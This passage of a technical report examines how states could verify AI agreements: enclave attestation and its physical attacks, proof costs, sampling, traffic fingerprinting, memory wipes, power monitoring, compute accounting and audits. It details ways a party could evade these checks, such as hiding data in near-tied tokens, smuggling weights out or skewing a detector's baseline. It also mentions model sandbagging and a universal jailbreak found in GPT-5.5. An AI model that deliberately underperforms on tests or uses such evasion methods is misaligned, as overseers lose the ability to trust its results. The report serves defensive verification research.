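The assumption about physical possession suits the cloud customers for whom companies designed enclaves. A cloud company normally runs the server's software and keeps the server in its building. AMD's design protects against a company that attacks through the software, but relies on that company to keep the hardware physically secure. This reliance makes some sense because strangers cannot easily get into a large data centre, and a cloud company caught opening up its customers' machines would lose a lot of business. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the cloud companies' enclave services as essentially joint products, in which the chip maker supplies the enclave and the cloud company guards the hardware.

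State A, by contrast, owns the data centre, wants B to believe the claim, and can give its engineers unlimited time alone with the machines. With only a signing key, A could sign a report that the agreed program was running with fingerprint *c* while the hardware served something else. A would not need to break the enclave's secrecy, since the weights inside are its own.

In two projects in autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment obtained signing keys from Intel's attestation system and forged reports that passed the standard checks, according to the Ritual employee's post. The later project, TEE.fail, affected the newest server designs from both Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that it also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's enclave.

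Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia, which had heard from the researchers in June, acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a public statement (Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*).

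In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The manufacturers can fairly answer that their documents had always excluded it. But the exclusion doesn't help B, because it leaves B having to trust A.

In December 2025, AMD released extra protections against a different flaw that requires physical access, though it repeated that the flaw was out of scope (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). The weakness behind the 2025 findings is harder to fix. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that this would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and that waiting for such a fix is not realistic at present. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported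 a cheaper attack that can fake attestation on an up-to-date Intel system. The attacker must already control the server's software, as A would in its own data centre, and needs brief physical access and a device costing under $200.

### Vouching for the machine

Most defences proposed since then leave the chip as it is and try to establish who has it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary attestation shows which code is running but not where. Claim 1 names a data centre, so attestation leaves that part unproven even if nobody tampers with anything. A user may also check one machine and end up connected to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying an attestation report to a network connection, and that none prevented this.

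Rezabek and colleagues add a second signed statement, from a separate security module on the server whose certificate comes from the data-centre operator. The verifier checks that both statements describe the same physical machine. Intel has a simpler scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies that the owner signs a statement that it owns the machine with a given identity number. The verifier then looks for the same number in the attestation evidence. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works similarly for chips from several manufacturers and adds only a few milliseconds to each check.

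According to the Ritual employee's post, Microsoft and Amazon provide such endorsements by signing for the machines behind their attestation reports. Google did not do so for its Intel and AMD virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on it.

All these schemes still require trust in an institution. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by cheating. Sakurai excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines and accepts that the whole scheme depends on the organisation's physical security. If A owns the data centre, A would be endorsing its own claim.

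A could instead put its model in a data centre run by a company in a neutral country. B could then rely on an operator with no stake in the result. But the host's staff would have physical access to the machines holding A's weights, and some of the 2025 attacks exposed protected data as well as signing keys, so the staff might be able to steal the weights.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads trust across several independent organisations, which jointly keep a public register linking individual chips to verified locations. Sakurai reports that adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence that takes effort to gather, such as members seeing the machine in person. If B's experts were among the witnesses, they could confirm that a chip was in the named building without seeing any weights. However, they would still be acting as inspectors, and A could open the server after they left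 unless they also sealed or guarded it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that using enclaves to verify AI workloads under a treaty still requires research and development. Some researchers are trying to do without a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving the data centre instead.

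## What do proofs, attestation and audits cost at frontier scale?

Proving that a language model gave a certain answer takes tens to thousands of times as much computation as producing the answer. Running the same model in an enclave adds a few per cent of overhead. This gap largely determines how many of A's answers B can check, and with which tool.

### Measured proving times

Researchers usually state the cost per token, the word fragments that language models read and write. zkLLM, a system from 2024, proves that a model processed a text correctly in a single pass. DeepProve covers a whole generated answer. VeriLoRA covers one step of a type of fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) that changes only a small add-on to the model. Xia and colleagues collected the developers' figures for all three systems and for zkLLMPoT, the audit design that proves a test score.

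The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover from MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time. The startup Attestable advertises similar speeds.

| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Hardware | Reported speed | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one pass | 13 billion | one A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
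| DeepProve | a whole answer | 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | 0.70 |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | one A100 | 122–249 s per step | – |
| zkLLMPoT | a test score | 13 billion | one A100 | 131 s for 512 tokens | 0.26 |
| Attestable (vendor's figure) | an answer | 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 |
| Sable | a whole answer, without hiding the weights | 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
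| FlashProve | by default, one token per 1,024-token window | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | one H100 | 111 tokens a second | 0.009 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Attestable calls its numbers alpha results. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had not named its proof system by August, so outsiders could not assess its soundness. MoonMath.ai also has a commercial interest, but it has published Sable's code and the commands it used for its measurements. The zkLLMPoT time is the sum of separate benchmarks. FlashProve's speed counts every token in the window, but by default its proof checks only the choice of the next token.

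Xia and colleagues also ran several of the older systems. DeepProve reached 89% of its reported speed in a comparable setting. zkLLM's public code took 47.8 seconds for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. Its developers had reported just over half that time for a model nearly twice the size, but they used different code and a different version of the GPU.

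Proving training is even less practical. VeriLoRA reports that a proved training step takes about 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one, and Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,000 times for a 7-billion-weight model. Even at 1,000 times, proving a three-month training run would take 250 years on the chips that did the training.

### Why proving is slow

AI chips are fast because they contain circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk. Elliptic-curve proof systems such as zkLLM calculate with numbers about 256 bits long. Multiplying two such numbers takes many smaller integer operations, and until very recently these operations ran on other parts of the GPU, leaving the fast circuits idle.

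Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹, so every number fits in a single machine word, but totals wrap around sooner. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, and if a total could pass the prime, A could replace it with a wrong number that is equal modulo the prime. Sable's proof must therefore show at every step that the numbers stay within bounds. Even so, Solberg reports that Sable, running on a newer GPU, needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per weight and token than zkLLM.

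A second cause is the number of intermediate results. Ordinary inference discards most of them within milliseconds, but a proof has to account for each one. For a single text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers and makes 700 billion table lookups. At four bytes each, the committed numbers alone would take up 2.4 terabytes, but the GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory. The prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store.

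The weights also take up more space when encoded for a proof. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) worked with a 70-billion-weight model that took up about 560 gigabytes as eight-byte integers and would have taken 2.24 terabytes as elements of their proof system's field. They had to keep weights on disk and commit to them in batches.

Whether a proof is possible often depends on memory. Xia and colleagues found that one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-weight model did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte A100, but an 80-gigabyte version finished it in 327 seconds. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a text of about 32,000 tokens. The model that Attestable used for its benchmarks accepts 256,000 tokens, according to noze, but Attestable's prover stops at 16,000.

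### A trillion tokens a day

Suppose A's service handles a trillion tokens a day, or 1,000 tokens each for a billion users. At zkLLM's reported speed, each token takes 803/2,048 = 0.39 seconds to prove, so a trillion tokens take 3.9 × 10¹¹ seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so A would need about 4.5 million A100s running around the clock.

At Sable's speed the number falls to about 260,000 GPUs. Solberg prices one 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 million a day. Proving four texts together reduces this to about $11 million, because they share the work on the weights. FlashProve would need about 104,000 H100s. Each of its weight commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches, so A would also have to file a new commitment about every 25 minutes if it used batches of 24 windows, as in FlashProve's benchmark.

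All these figures are for models probably smaller than A's. The leading US developers do not publish the sizes of their models, and the total number of weights would not be enough to work out how much computing a proof needs, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts. In Solberg's tests, a 30-billion-weight mixture that uses 3 billion weights per token took 84.7 seconds, against 121.8 for a 32-billion-weight model that uses them all. Using about a tenth of the weights saved less than a third of the time. FlashProve does much better on mixtures. If the computing it needs grew in proportion to the weights used, a model that used 100 billion per token would need around 650,000 H100s.

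Proofs take longer per token for longer texts, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 1.57 times as long to prove a model's computation on one text of 16,384 tokens as on four texts of 4,096 tokens each. AI agents that work for hours on a large codebase can accumulate far longer texts.

A also loses some quality and speed by serving a model that the prover can handle. Sable's integer version of its 32-billion-weight model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the loss was small in practice, at most 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds to run the integer version on a task that ordinary serving software completed in just over one second.

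Special-purpose chips could make proving faster. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware designs. Reported speedups were sometimes several hundred times over ordinary processors, but more often 12 to 46 times over GPUs. Only three designs had been tested on neural networks, all of them image-recognition models. One design made sumcheck, one part of the proof, eight times faster, but the whole proof became at most 1.64 times faster because the other parts took as long as before. A chip also takes years to develop, while the preferred proof methods have changed several times in the past few years.

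Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as its inference. If a new chip made the entire proof 46 times faster, A would still need about as many chips for proving as for serving. A state that wanted an agreement badly enough might pay for that, but no AI company would do so voluntarily.

### Checking a sample

B can instead ask for proofs of a random sample, as in the earlier example of 300 requests. If a fraction *f* of A's records break the rule, *k* independent random checks find no violations with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. A 95% chance requires about 3/*f* checks, regardless of the total number of records.

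| Share of records that break the rule | Checks for a 95% chance | GPU-hours with zkLLM | GPU-hours with Sable | Cost with Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 67 | 8 | $19 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 670 | 77 | $190 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 6,700 | 770 | $1,900 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 670,000 | 77,000 | $190,000 |

Here a record is a text of 2,048 tokens for zkLLM and 4,096 for Sable. B can also spread the checks over time. If A cheats on 0.1% of records every day and B checks 100 records a day, B has a 95% chance of catching A within a month.

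Sampling makes proofs affordable, but it can miss cheating that involves only a small share of tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, 0.1% is a billion tokens, enough for an unfiled model to do a lot of work. B therefore can't estimate the cost of the checks until it decides how much cheating it can tolerate. It should also sample by token instead of by record, because otherwise A could put its violations into a few very long records.

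The need to keep the weights secret limits B's choice of prover. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable does not hide them completely. Solberg estimates that they would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs, which B would have within a week if it asked for 3,000 a day. MoonMath.ai intends the current version of Sable for openly published models.

A must fix its records before B picks the sample, and it must also have no influence over the choice. Lim and Yong tested a scheme in which the sample depends only on A's own commitments. A can then falsify a record, see which parts would be sampled, and keep changing the record slightly until the sample misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. The random choice therefore has to come from B or a public source. A refusal to answer must count as a failed check, since otherwise A could refuse the checks it would fail.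 The records also have to be complete, because a sample can't include an answer that A never recorded.

Finally, the formula assumes that checking a bad record always exposes it. That may not hold if only part of the record is proved. To save time, Lim and Yong divide the model's computation into chunks and prove the first, the last and a random selection of the rest. For a 1.1-billion-weight model, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them. If A uses a different model throughout, most chunks will be false, so a partial proof is likely to expose the record in much less time. But A might be able to run the filed model too and falsify the record at a single point. The five random chunks, drawn from the 45 between the first and last, would include that point only 11% of the time, so B would do better with full proofs of fewer records.

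For the 70-billion-weight model, the proof's chance of covering a single false chunk was lower, at 1.9%. Proving five of the 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds on a large server without GPUs. B would need 160 independent checks of the same kind of fault to have a 95% chance of covering a false chunk at least once.

### What enclaves cost

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the enclave company Confidential.ai, compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower.

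The GPUs calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, sending them one by one made the work 2.41 times slower, but bundling them cut the slowdown to 4%. Standard serving software can lose 30–40% of its performance for reasons like this, so the low figures depend on careful configuration. Bundling does not help with the encrypted traffic between GPUs.

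The benchmark did not cover start-up, attestation itself or traffic between servers. Frontier training spreads one run over thousands of GPUs in many servers, so this traffic may raise the loss above the 10–13% measured on a single server.

For serving, though, attestation requires far fewer extra GPUs than proofs. At the speed of Solberg's integer software, reading a trillion tokens a day would occupy about 5,300 GPUs, and writing that many would take more. A 3% loss from attestation would add about 160 GPUs, while proving everything with Sable would add 260,000. However, attestation gives a weaker guarantee, and the 3% excludes the cost of guarding the machines against physical attacks that can forge attestation reports.

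### Running the computation again

B could also check a record by re-execution, which means running the recorded computation again and comparing the results. At the speed of Solberg's software, 3,000 records of 4,096 tokens would take about an hour and a half on one GPU, compared with 77 hours for the proofs. But whoever repeats the computation needs the weights, so A and B would have to agree on a machine or a trusted intermediary to hold them.

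Honest runs can also produce different results. AI chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order can vary with the software, the type of chip and the number of requests being handled at once. Most of these differences are tiny, but as with the integer copies, one can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and so change the rest of the answer.

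In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the operator hashes intermediate results during fine-tuning or inference and stores them. An enclave later repeats randomly chosen blocks of a few layers each and accepts small differences from the original results, within a tolerance. The enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, so the model can be much larger than the enclave's memory. A cheating operator could make changes that stay within the tolerance, so B has to work out how much harm such changes could do.

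Xia and colleagues report that recording with this system slowed training by 11–36% and took up 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-weight model. At that rate, a billion examples would take up 87–148 petabytes.

Another approach is to make the runs identical. In Verde, a 2025 system, several providers do the same job, and a referee traces any disagreement to a single operation and repeats only that. Xia and colleagues note that this works if at least one provider is honest. The providers must add numbers in the same order on every chip, which can slow them down. Each provider also needs the weights, which A would be unlikely to allow. Integer models avoid the rounding problem because whole numbers give the same total in any order. If A already served an integer model for proofs, B could use exact re-execution for most checks and use proofs only where nobody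 else may see the weights.

### What people cost

No treaty has yet sent inspectors into a frontier AI data centre, so any price for human audits is an assumption. If B employed 20 specialists at $500,000 each a year, including travel and security, they would cost $10 million a year. Proving a trillion tokens with Sable would cost more than that in a single day. Proving only a sample would cost much less than the specialists, since 3,000 Sable proofs a day would cost about $70,000 a year in computing.

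Proofs and attestation also need specialists to review the code, investigate failures and watch over the machines. Much of this work must be repeated whenever A changes its model design or software. If A updates its software weekly and B's engineers need a month to review each version, hiring a second team will help only if the work can be divided. A may have to release updates less often so that B can keep up.

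## How can a proof be tied to real machines and to activity nobody declared?

Even if A could prove every answer, the proofs would be just as valid if A had made them on computers elsewhere while the data centre named in claim 1 served a different model or trained a new one.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes the same gap in a business setting. An AI agent placing a client's $7.35 million order has to show that the order is within the client's $10 million limit. The agent commits to the amount and proves, in about six milliseconds, that the committed number is below the limit. But if the company's books showed an order for $12.5 million, the agent could still commit to $7.35 million, and the proof would pass.

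Gopalakrishna addresses this by making the proof inside an enclave. The attestation report includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof includes a hash of the report, so nobody can swap one without the other. The scheme has so far run only with a mock attestation authority. It shows which program made the commitment, but not what data somebody fed to that program. It also works only if no order can go through without a proof, because "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one." For B, such an endpoint is any chip that A can use without leaving a record.

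Baker and colleagues therefore separate checks on declared computing from checks that no undeclared computing took place, in either known or hidden data centres. Proofs, attestation and re-execution can check only declared computing. To check for undeclared computing, B needs physical evidence about the machines.

### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that could start at once. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

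A chip could also help prove its own location. Several servers in known places send it random numbers, which it signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond came from at most 100 kilometres away. A can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. This shows B only the chip's rough location, which A may prefer to a visit. However, if A extracts the chip's signing key, it can leave a small device with the key at the declared address and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before B could rely on this method.

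An inventory tells B how much computing A could do, but not what A does with it.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

All data entering or leaving a data centre pass through a limited number of cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a device on these cables that hashes all traffic and sends B only the hashes. A must store the traffic. B can later pick some of the hashes, and A must submit the matching traffic to a secure facility, which checks it against the work A declared. If A had served an unfiled model from the data centre, the model's answers would be in the hashed traffic, and re-running the filed model would not reproduce them.

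An optical splitter gives A a copy of the signal that carries the hashes to B, so A can check that nothing else gets out. The device must also stop A from hiding messages in legitimate traffic. Network packets contain fields whose values are largely arbitrary, such as port numbers. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that A and B generate jointly, each committing to a contribution before either reveals one. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so A can't signal through their timing.

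The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the check tolerates small rounding differences, A can choose between nearly tied words and so hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, A could hide 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

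The device still needs testing in hardware, and it only works if guards make sure that the building has no other cable or radio link. It makes it hard to get a trained model out of the building, but it doesn't stop A from training one inside.

### Re-running inference and training

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that checkers often don't have to tolerate rounding differences. Common inference software gives exactly the same result each time under the same conditions if it avoids operations whose order depends on chance. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of Nvidia GPU, so B doesn't need the same hardware. A would have to log details such as the software version and how many requests each GPU handled together.

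The rounding errors are then evidence about the machines. If A added a hidden request to a group, or ran the model on hardware other than what it declared, the last digits could reveal it.

Re-running can also check how A trained a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that developers keep a training transcript, a record of the data, the code and regular snapshots of the weights. A verifier picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between them and compares the result. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes tests for forged transcripts. One uses the fact that a model tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it. If a developer lists the wrong data for a stretch of training, this effect is missing for the listed data.

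Later work has extended the idea to inference and found more ways to cheat. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could design synthetic training data or code to fool the checks, and they list tests for such tricks as an open problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue "receipts" for the data that AI chips process, but it also leaves open how to stop a developer from disguising extra computation as training data. For example, if an undeclared model wrote the data, a receipt for the training run would not include the computing that went into that model.

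Exact re-execution is also harder for training than for inference. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that a developer would have to freeze its entire software stack or keep rechecking it. The author advised starting with inference and, for now, auditing models after training. Like a proof of training, a transcript covers only the run that A hands over.

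### Emptying the memory

A hidden training run has to keep its weights somewhere, so B could make A erase its machines regularly and prove that it did. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software method for this in 2010. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold. If the device can return all of it, it had no room to keep anything else.

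Sending enough data to fill a rack of AI chips with 500 terabytes of memory and disks would take two to three hours. A 2011 protocol instead sends a short random seed, from which the device computes the data to fill its memory. These early methods assumed that the device had no outside help during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) relaxes this assumption by setting a deadline for each reply that a distant helper could not meet.

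Amodo's *Memory Wipes* applies the protocol to AI hardware. Each memory location is filled with a hash of several earlier values, so computing a value requires computing those before it. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations. On Amodo's test machine, the main processor can compute about 41,000 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for a reply, but reconstructing a missing value takes at least 65,536. The prover can therefore answer in time only if it has stored the value.

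Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and could take over 24 hours with them. In its test, a one-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160. If B demanded a weekly wipe, A would lose a seventh of its computing time with the disks included and about 0.4% without them. A would also have to wipe all connected machines at once, because otherwise it could move the hidden model from one to the next, and even network switches have some memory.

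Some memory must also hold the operating system and drivers. Amodo hopes to get this below one gibibyte. But if A could hide a tenth of a gibibyte on each tray in a data centre with 25,000 trays, that would be enough for a two-terabyte model. A could also smuggle the model out through its answers before the wipe, since sending it at 40 million bits per second would take less than five days. The traffic device does not limit hidden data coming in, so A could bring the model back disguised as users' requests. Weekly wipes are therefore much more useful if B can also check the answers bit for bit.

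Timing can also give B clues while the machines are running. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, to a GPU and time the replies. A slow reply can mean that the GPU is busy with something else or that data supposedly in its memory are stored elsewhere. They present these measurements as indicators rather than proofs.

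*Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* sketches a way to keep a chip's memory full so that it can't do other work, but expresses doubt that the problem is worth solving this way. Its simpler alternative is to put the GPUs in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together.

### Listening to the power supply

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

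Earlier detectors learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work, and could fail against disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson cites Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whose detection rate fell to 43% for one such disguise. Kimpson's detector learns only from declared work and flags everything that doesn't resemble it. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

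One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idling. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so B would need a much stricter rule or have to investigate only patterns that many chips share. Even a correct alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be ordinary scientific computing.

A could sabotage the detector by slipping training into B's recording of the declared work. The recording that set Kimpson's alarm threshold was about 28 minutes long, and adding 90 seconds of training to it made the detector miss one of the disguises. The detector still raised no false alarms, so B would have had no sign that anything was wrong. B's inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the detector with hidden training of their own. Kimpson used a very small model on a single GPU, and none of the disguises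 was designed to fool this detector, so how well it would work against a determined state is unknown.

### An account that must balance

B can combine this evidence to test claim 3 for the data centres it knows about. Baker and colleagues call the method compute accounting. B estimates how much computing the chips could have done and subtracts the declared work that it has checked:

chips × hours × peak speed × usable share − declared work = unexplained remainder

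The usable share is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. According to Baker and colleagues, this share can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software.

Suppose A has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and B checks a period of 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. B estimates the usable share at 40%, but this estimate could be off by a tenth in either direction. A has declared 270 × 10²⁴ operations.

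| In units of 10²⁴ operations | Usable share 36% | Usable share 40% | Usable share 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chips could have done | 259 | 288 | 317 |
| Declared work | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Unexplained remainder | −11 | 18 | 47 |

The negative remainder shows that 36% is too low, since A did more than that. At most 47 units are missing, so B can rule out a violation if the agreement bans undeclared training runs of more than 100 units (10²⁶ operations), but not if the limit is 10 units.

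The uncertainty grows with the number of chips, but the limit stays the same. If A had ten such data centres, up to 470 units could be missing, enough for four forbidden runs. To rule out a single run, B would have to know the usable share to within about 3.5% of its value, and A would have to declare nearly everything. Averaging over many sites wouldn't help much, because a secret software improvement could raise the usable share at all of them.

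The account can also make an honest A look guilty. If A's chips often wait for users and reach only 25% of their peak speed, A has 180 units to declare. B, still assuming 40%, would find 108 units missing, more than a forbidden run would use. Current sensors could show when the chips were idle, and re-running some of the declared work would show how much time and power it needs. Kimpson cites a separate analysis with Baker and Graham in which the limit on hidden computing "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run work this way.

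B could also make large-scale training impractical instead of measuring it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restricting the connections between groups to what text inference needs. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and four bytes per token, a group would need to send only about one megabyte per second. In ordinary large-scale training, groups exchange updates for all the weights at every step. For a trillion weights, that could be two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at this speed. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so B would have to lower the limit over time, and at some point the limit would interfere with inference.

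### Sites that nobody declared

All these methods apply only to machines B knows about. At the speeds in the example, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 35,000 chips for 2,000 hours. A could put them in one secret data centre or spread them over seven sites with 5,000 chips each.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, and A would need them however it divided the training. But a count of chips would also contain errors. If factories had delivered two million such chips to A, B would have to trace more than 98% of them to be sure that 35,000 were not missing. Smuggled chips and chips sold before the agreement would make this harder. If A made its own chips, B would also need access to A's factories.

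People may be a better source of information about undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and suppliers' staff may also know about a secret site. A would probably watch anyone who might talk, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement require A to send many employees on routine visits to a nearby building secured by B, so that A can't tell which of them reported something. B could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions.

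Rewards can encourage whistleblowers, at least in domestic cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. But someone who exposes a state's secret AI project to a rival risks much more than a financial whistleblower does, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective such programmes are. A could also limit how many people understand the whole project.

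That leaves satellite images, intercepted communications, hacking and spies. B can use all of these without A's consent, but other countries will find it hard to check what B reports. If B finds a secret site this way, it may have to choose between proving its case and protecting its sources.

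## What can a human auditor judge that a fixed proof cannot?

A model may be dangerous even if A has declared it and runs it in a data centre that B watches. A's second claim, that the filed model passed agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, is only as useful as the tests. Suppose the main test has 200 questions about breaking into computer networks, the limit is 50 correct answers, and A proves in zero knowledge that the filed model got 40. B can be practically certain of the score but still has to work out what it implies about how dangerous the model is.

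The questions may test what the model knows about hacking rather than whether it can hack. The testers may not have given it the software tools a real attacker would use, or more than one attempt at each problem. Or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done worse than it would with a real user, which researchers call sandbagging. The proof would still be valid in all these cases, because it covers only what A and B thought to ask in advance. An auditor with access to the model and its developers can notice something odd and change their questions to investigate it.

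### Inside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders audit the safety and security of leading AI developers, with deep access to information the companies do not publish.

An auditor checking claim 2 might start with A's safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough to use. A might argue that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, since it scored only 40, and that filters would block any user who asked for one. The auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports each step. A low score on written questions only weakly supports the first step if A's engineers have watched the model break into a test network.

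The auditor reads internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and records of who approved the release. The auditor also interviews staff to learn how A makes decisions in practice, which may differ from the written policy. Finally, the auditor repeats a sample of A's tests and tries a version of the model without safeguards to see how much harm it could do if somebody got around them.

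Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the audit when they find something unexpected. They warn that if the scope is narrow, a company can formally meet a commitment while leaving critical risks unexamined. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

A particular concern is that an auditor may check one part of a company and mistake it for the whole. A developer usually has many versions of a model, and the auditor may see the best-behaved one. Someone may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help if a larger program splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. A company with a well-protected public service may store its weights carelessly. A proof of a test score would reveal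 none of these problems. The party requesting the proof could demand further proofs for some of them, but it would have to think of the problems first.

The auditor's freedom has drawbacks too. Two auditors may reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and nobody can quantify the chance that an auditor is wrong, as cryptographers can with soundness. An auditor who changes the tests halfway through may also favour tests that confirm a first impression. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. That is hard to reconcile with changing the tests after a surprise, unless auditors report the planned tests separately from those added later.

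Deep access also increases A's fear of theft. The paper suggests that auditors work on A's premises or on monitored computers, and that different people see different secrets. It mentions a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to protect the model from the testers and the tests from the developer. So far this has been tried only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

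### Findings outside the plan

AI companies themselves say outsiders notice things the companies miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for outside assessments.

In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), they took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way to bypass the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. If OpenAI had instead proved that the model refused every request on a fixed list, the proof could have been valid without revealing the jailbreak. OpenAI said it had since fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on the company's claim.

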